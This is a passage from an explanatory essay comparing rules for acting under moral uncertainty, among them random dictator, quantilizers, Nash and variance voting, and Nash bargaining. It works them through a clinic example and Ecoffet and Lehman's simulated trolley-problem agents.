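The random-dictator rule needs even less information, because it uses only the act that each objective ranks first. With equal weights, the clinic does A half the time, C half the time, and never B. Changing the scale of the scores or listing A twice doesn't affect these probabilities, and exaggerating a score affects them only if it changes which act an objective ranks first. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) reports that this is the only lottery rule that satisfies a set of axioms from Allan Gibbard, which are closely related to Arrow's.

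They also describe the rule's worst fault, which is that it can exclude an act that is almost perfect by the standards of both theories. If one moral theory scores three acts 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them 100, 99 and 0, the rule never selects the middle act. The rule also violates independence, because removing A makes B the best remaining act for welfare and raises B's probability from zero to a half.

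The other objection applies to any lottery in which each theory has a share. Suppose a theory in which the agent has 0.1 per cent credence favours shutting down the internet for ever, and all the others regard that as a disaster. A lottery with proportional shares has a one in a thousand chance of choosing the shutdown on each draw. An agent that draws afresh for every decision will therefore almost certainly choose it eventually, and the chance is already 63 per cent after a thousand independent draws. One could instead draw once, over whole plans, before switching the agent on. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would help, because many teams will build many agents, each with its own draw, and every revision of the credences would seem to require another. The clinic can protect itself by excluding such acts before the draw, but then the list of exclusions, not the lottery, decides whether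 they are permissible.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 for AI systems whose designers don't fully trust the scores, use a ranking in a different way. A quantilizer starts from a default lottery, orders the acts by score, and draws from the best fraction q of the default. Suppose the default gives A, B and C a third each, the clinic uses welfare scores, and q is one half. A's third fits inside the top half and B fills the remaining sixth, so the clinic does A two thirds of the time, B one third and C never. The result is the same whether welfare is measured in healthy months or healthy years, because the order of the acts doesn't change.

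The rule guarantees that no act becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the default, so the expected amount of any harm that the scores leave out is at most 1/q times what it would have been. If q is one half, that expected harm can at most double. A maximiser has no such limit, since it can choose with certainty an act that the default almost never selects. This is a good reason to randomise, provided that the default is safe.

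But the quantilizer ignores the size of every difference, so the clinic would do B as often when A leads by decades as when A leads by minutes. It also violates independence. If C drops out and the default becomes an even split between A and B, A fills the whole top half and B's probability falls from a third to zero. To apply the quantilizer to both objectives together, the clinic also needs a combined ranking, which requires trading welfare against promises in some way.

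### Votes in simulated trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman also built two rules that need no common unit and tested them in an early experiment on moral uncertainty in artificial agents. Their agents moved on small grids where a runaway trolley was heading for X people. A utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counted only harms that the agent caused. Ecoffet and Lehman varied X from 1 to 10 and the credence given to each theory.

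In the first rule, Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to spend for or against acts. The agent weights the votes by credence and does the act with the highest total. The rule is named after John Nash's idea of an equilibrium among competing players. When each run contained a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track, because each theory spent its whole budget whether the stakes were low or high. When a run contained two trolley problems, and the stakes of the second were unknown during the first vote, the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. There was now a second choice to compare the first with, and it was worth saving votes for it because it might matter more.

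Another grid offered a compromise:

| Act | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting almost never resulted in diverting the trolley. Variance voting, which adds the theories' scores after variance normalisation, did so whenever the two credences were fairly close.

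Variance voting also responded to the stakes in the simple problem. This is consistent with the proof because the rule measures the spread over all the situations that the agent meets, with X sometimes small and sometimes large. If each run is a single choice and X is spread evenly from 1 to 10, an agent with equal credences in the two theories diverts the trolley away from the X people and towards a single bystander only when X is above about 6.2. If the rule normalised each choice separately, the two theories would tie at every X above 1.

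The drawback is that the rule's decisions can depend on options that nobody wants. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" act that scored −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. Neither theory would ever choose it, yet adding it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. By the same simplified calculation, with X at 10, the utilitarian case for diverting is about 1.7 times as strong as the case against without the doomsday act, but only about 0.3 times as strong with it, because most of the utilitarian theory's influence then goes toward opposing that act. Adding the act did not affect Nash voting in this test.

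These were tiny simulations with one training run for each variant, and Nash voting often failed to stabilize. Both rules finally choose the act with the most votes, so the experiments compare ways of combining objectives and do not test how random an agent should be. They still demonstrate the faults convincingly, since simple arithmetic predicts most of them.

### Bargaining between objectives

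The remaining way out treats the objectives as parties to a negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply to moral theories a solution that Nash proposed for bargaining between people. The agent considers every lottery over the menu. For each lottery, take each objective's average score and subtract a baseline, which stands for what that objective would get if the parties failed to agree. Then choose the lottery that maximises the product

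(average welfare − welfare baseline) · (average promise-keeping − promise baseline)

If one objective counts for more, each factor gets its weight as an exponent.

One natural baseline is each objective's worst score on the menu. Shifting an objective's scores shifts its baseline by the same amount, so the differences from the baseline don't change. Measuring welfare in months instead of years multiplies every product by 12, so the best lottery stays the same. The rule therefore satisfies both kinds of invariance, and it uses the sizes of differences within each objective, which rankings omit.

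For the clinic, both baselines are 0. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Average welfare is 3a + 2b and average promise-keeping is 2b + 3c, so their sum is 3a + 4b + 3c, which is at most 4. If two positive numbers add up to at most 4, their product is at most 4, and it equals 4 only when both are 2. This requires the clinic to choose B with certainty.

Now suppose B scores 1 on each objective. The averages add up to 3a + 2b + 3c, which is at most 3, so the product is at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The clinic reaches this maximum only by choosing A and C with probability one half each. The rule randomises here because a coin toss between A and C gives each objective an average of 1.5, while the compromise B gives each only 1.

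The Nash product never selects a lottery if some act or other lottery does better on both objectives, which answers the earlier objection that a lottery can serve every objective worse than a steady compromise would. People can also disagree a good deal about the weights without changing the choice. With the original scores, the clinic always does B when welfare's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds. When welfare's share is three quarters, the clinic does A 25 per cent of the time and B the rest.

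With only two conflicting acts, the rule is much less impressive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that it then coincides with the random-dictator rule if the worst scores are the baseline. If B weren't available, the clinic would toss a coin between A and C, even if A gained 300 healthy years instead of 3. The proof about pairs shows that an invariant rule can't do otherwise.

The baseline also causes difficulties because it depends on which acts are available. If the clinic could also close for a month, the worst welfare score would be −9, and the products for the three original acts would become 12 × 0 = 0, 11 × 2 = 22 and 9 × 3 = 27. The clinic would then do C for certain, since no mixture does better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from acts that no other act or lottery improves on. This excludes closing, since A is better for welfare and no worse for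 promises. They point out that range or variance normalisation can use the same remedy, so it gives bargaining no special advantage.

A deeper problem appears when one decision is part of a larger one. Suppose Jenny divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the work on extinction. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. If she treats these as two decisions, the rule requires a coin toss for each, and a quarter of the time she kills someone and funds the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, the rule requires her to let the two die and fund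 the work on extinction, which scores 9 on both. No way of dividing her life into decisions is privileged, and nobody can bargain over a whole life at once.

Another objection concerns chance. The rule depends only on average scores, so if B scored exactly 1.5 on each objective, it would rate doing B every time the same as tossing a coin between A and C. Suppose a donor, James, is torn between charities for people and for animals and wants to split his money. The rule would rate splitting it the same as tossing a coin and sending everything to one of them. People who like to split their donations would probably disagree, and a patient might too.

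In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising the expected score, with the theories' scores normalised against each other. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explored a variant in which each theory's representative receives a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory, and the representatives then bargain. The clinic could give the representatives of welfare and promise-keeping half the appointment slots each and let them trade. It would then be dividing the slots between the theories instead of choosing between the theories by chance, which suits appointments better than it would suit a single kidney, since a kidney can't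 be divided.

### When ignoring the stakes is an advantage

The table shows the results of applying the main rules to the clinic's original scores with equal weights. The second column shows whether the unit of one objective can be changed without adjusting anything else.

| Rule | Unit can change freely | Independence | Sensitive to stakes with two acts | Every act has a chance | A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
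| Softmax on totals, T = 1 point | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21.2%, 57.6%, 21.2% |
| Range normalisation, then softmax at T = 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 29.4%, 41.1%, 29.4% |
| Product of the two scores | Yes, with a fixed zero | Yes | Only to ratios | Not with a zero score | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Random dictator | Yes | No | No | No | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| Quantilizer on totals, q = ½ | No | No | No | No | 16.7%, 66.7%, 16.7% |
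| Nash product | Yes | No | No | No | 0%, 100%, 0% |

Only softmax on totals responds to the size of the difference between two acts, which seems a strong point in its favour. But sensitivity to stakes is a drawback when one of the scores comes from a theory that is probably false. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, however, and if she multiplies her tiny credence by that number, she will devote nearly all her time and money to them. Softmax on expected scores would nearly always lead her to the same choice. With two acts and the worst scores as the baseline, the Nash product gives a theory with 1 per cent of her credence a 1 per cent chance of determining her choice, no matter how large a disaster it predicts.

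This protection depends on the baseline. Suppose instead that the baseline is doing nothing and that, on the 99 per cent theory, the two acts differ little in value and doing nothing falls below the worse act by 200 times that difference. If the 99 per cent theory's preferred act is no better than doing nothing on the 1 per cent theory, the Nash product selects the 1 per cent theory's preferred act with probability 1, because this gives up only a small share of the 99 per cent theory's gain over doing nothing.

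The clinic's two objectives aren't rival theories, and its manager is sure that both matter. If the staff measured welfare properly, she has much less reason than Heiyau to worry about a large welfare score. For her, a rule that gives the same probabilities whether three or three hundred healthy years are at stake ignores information she has.
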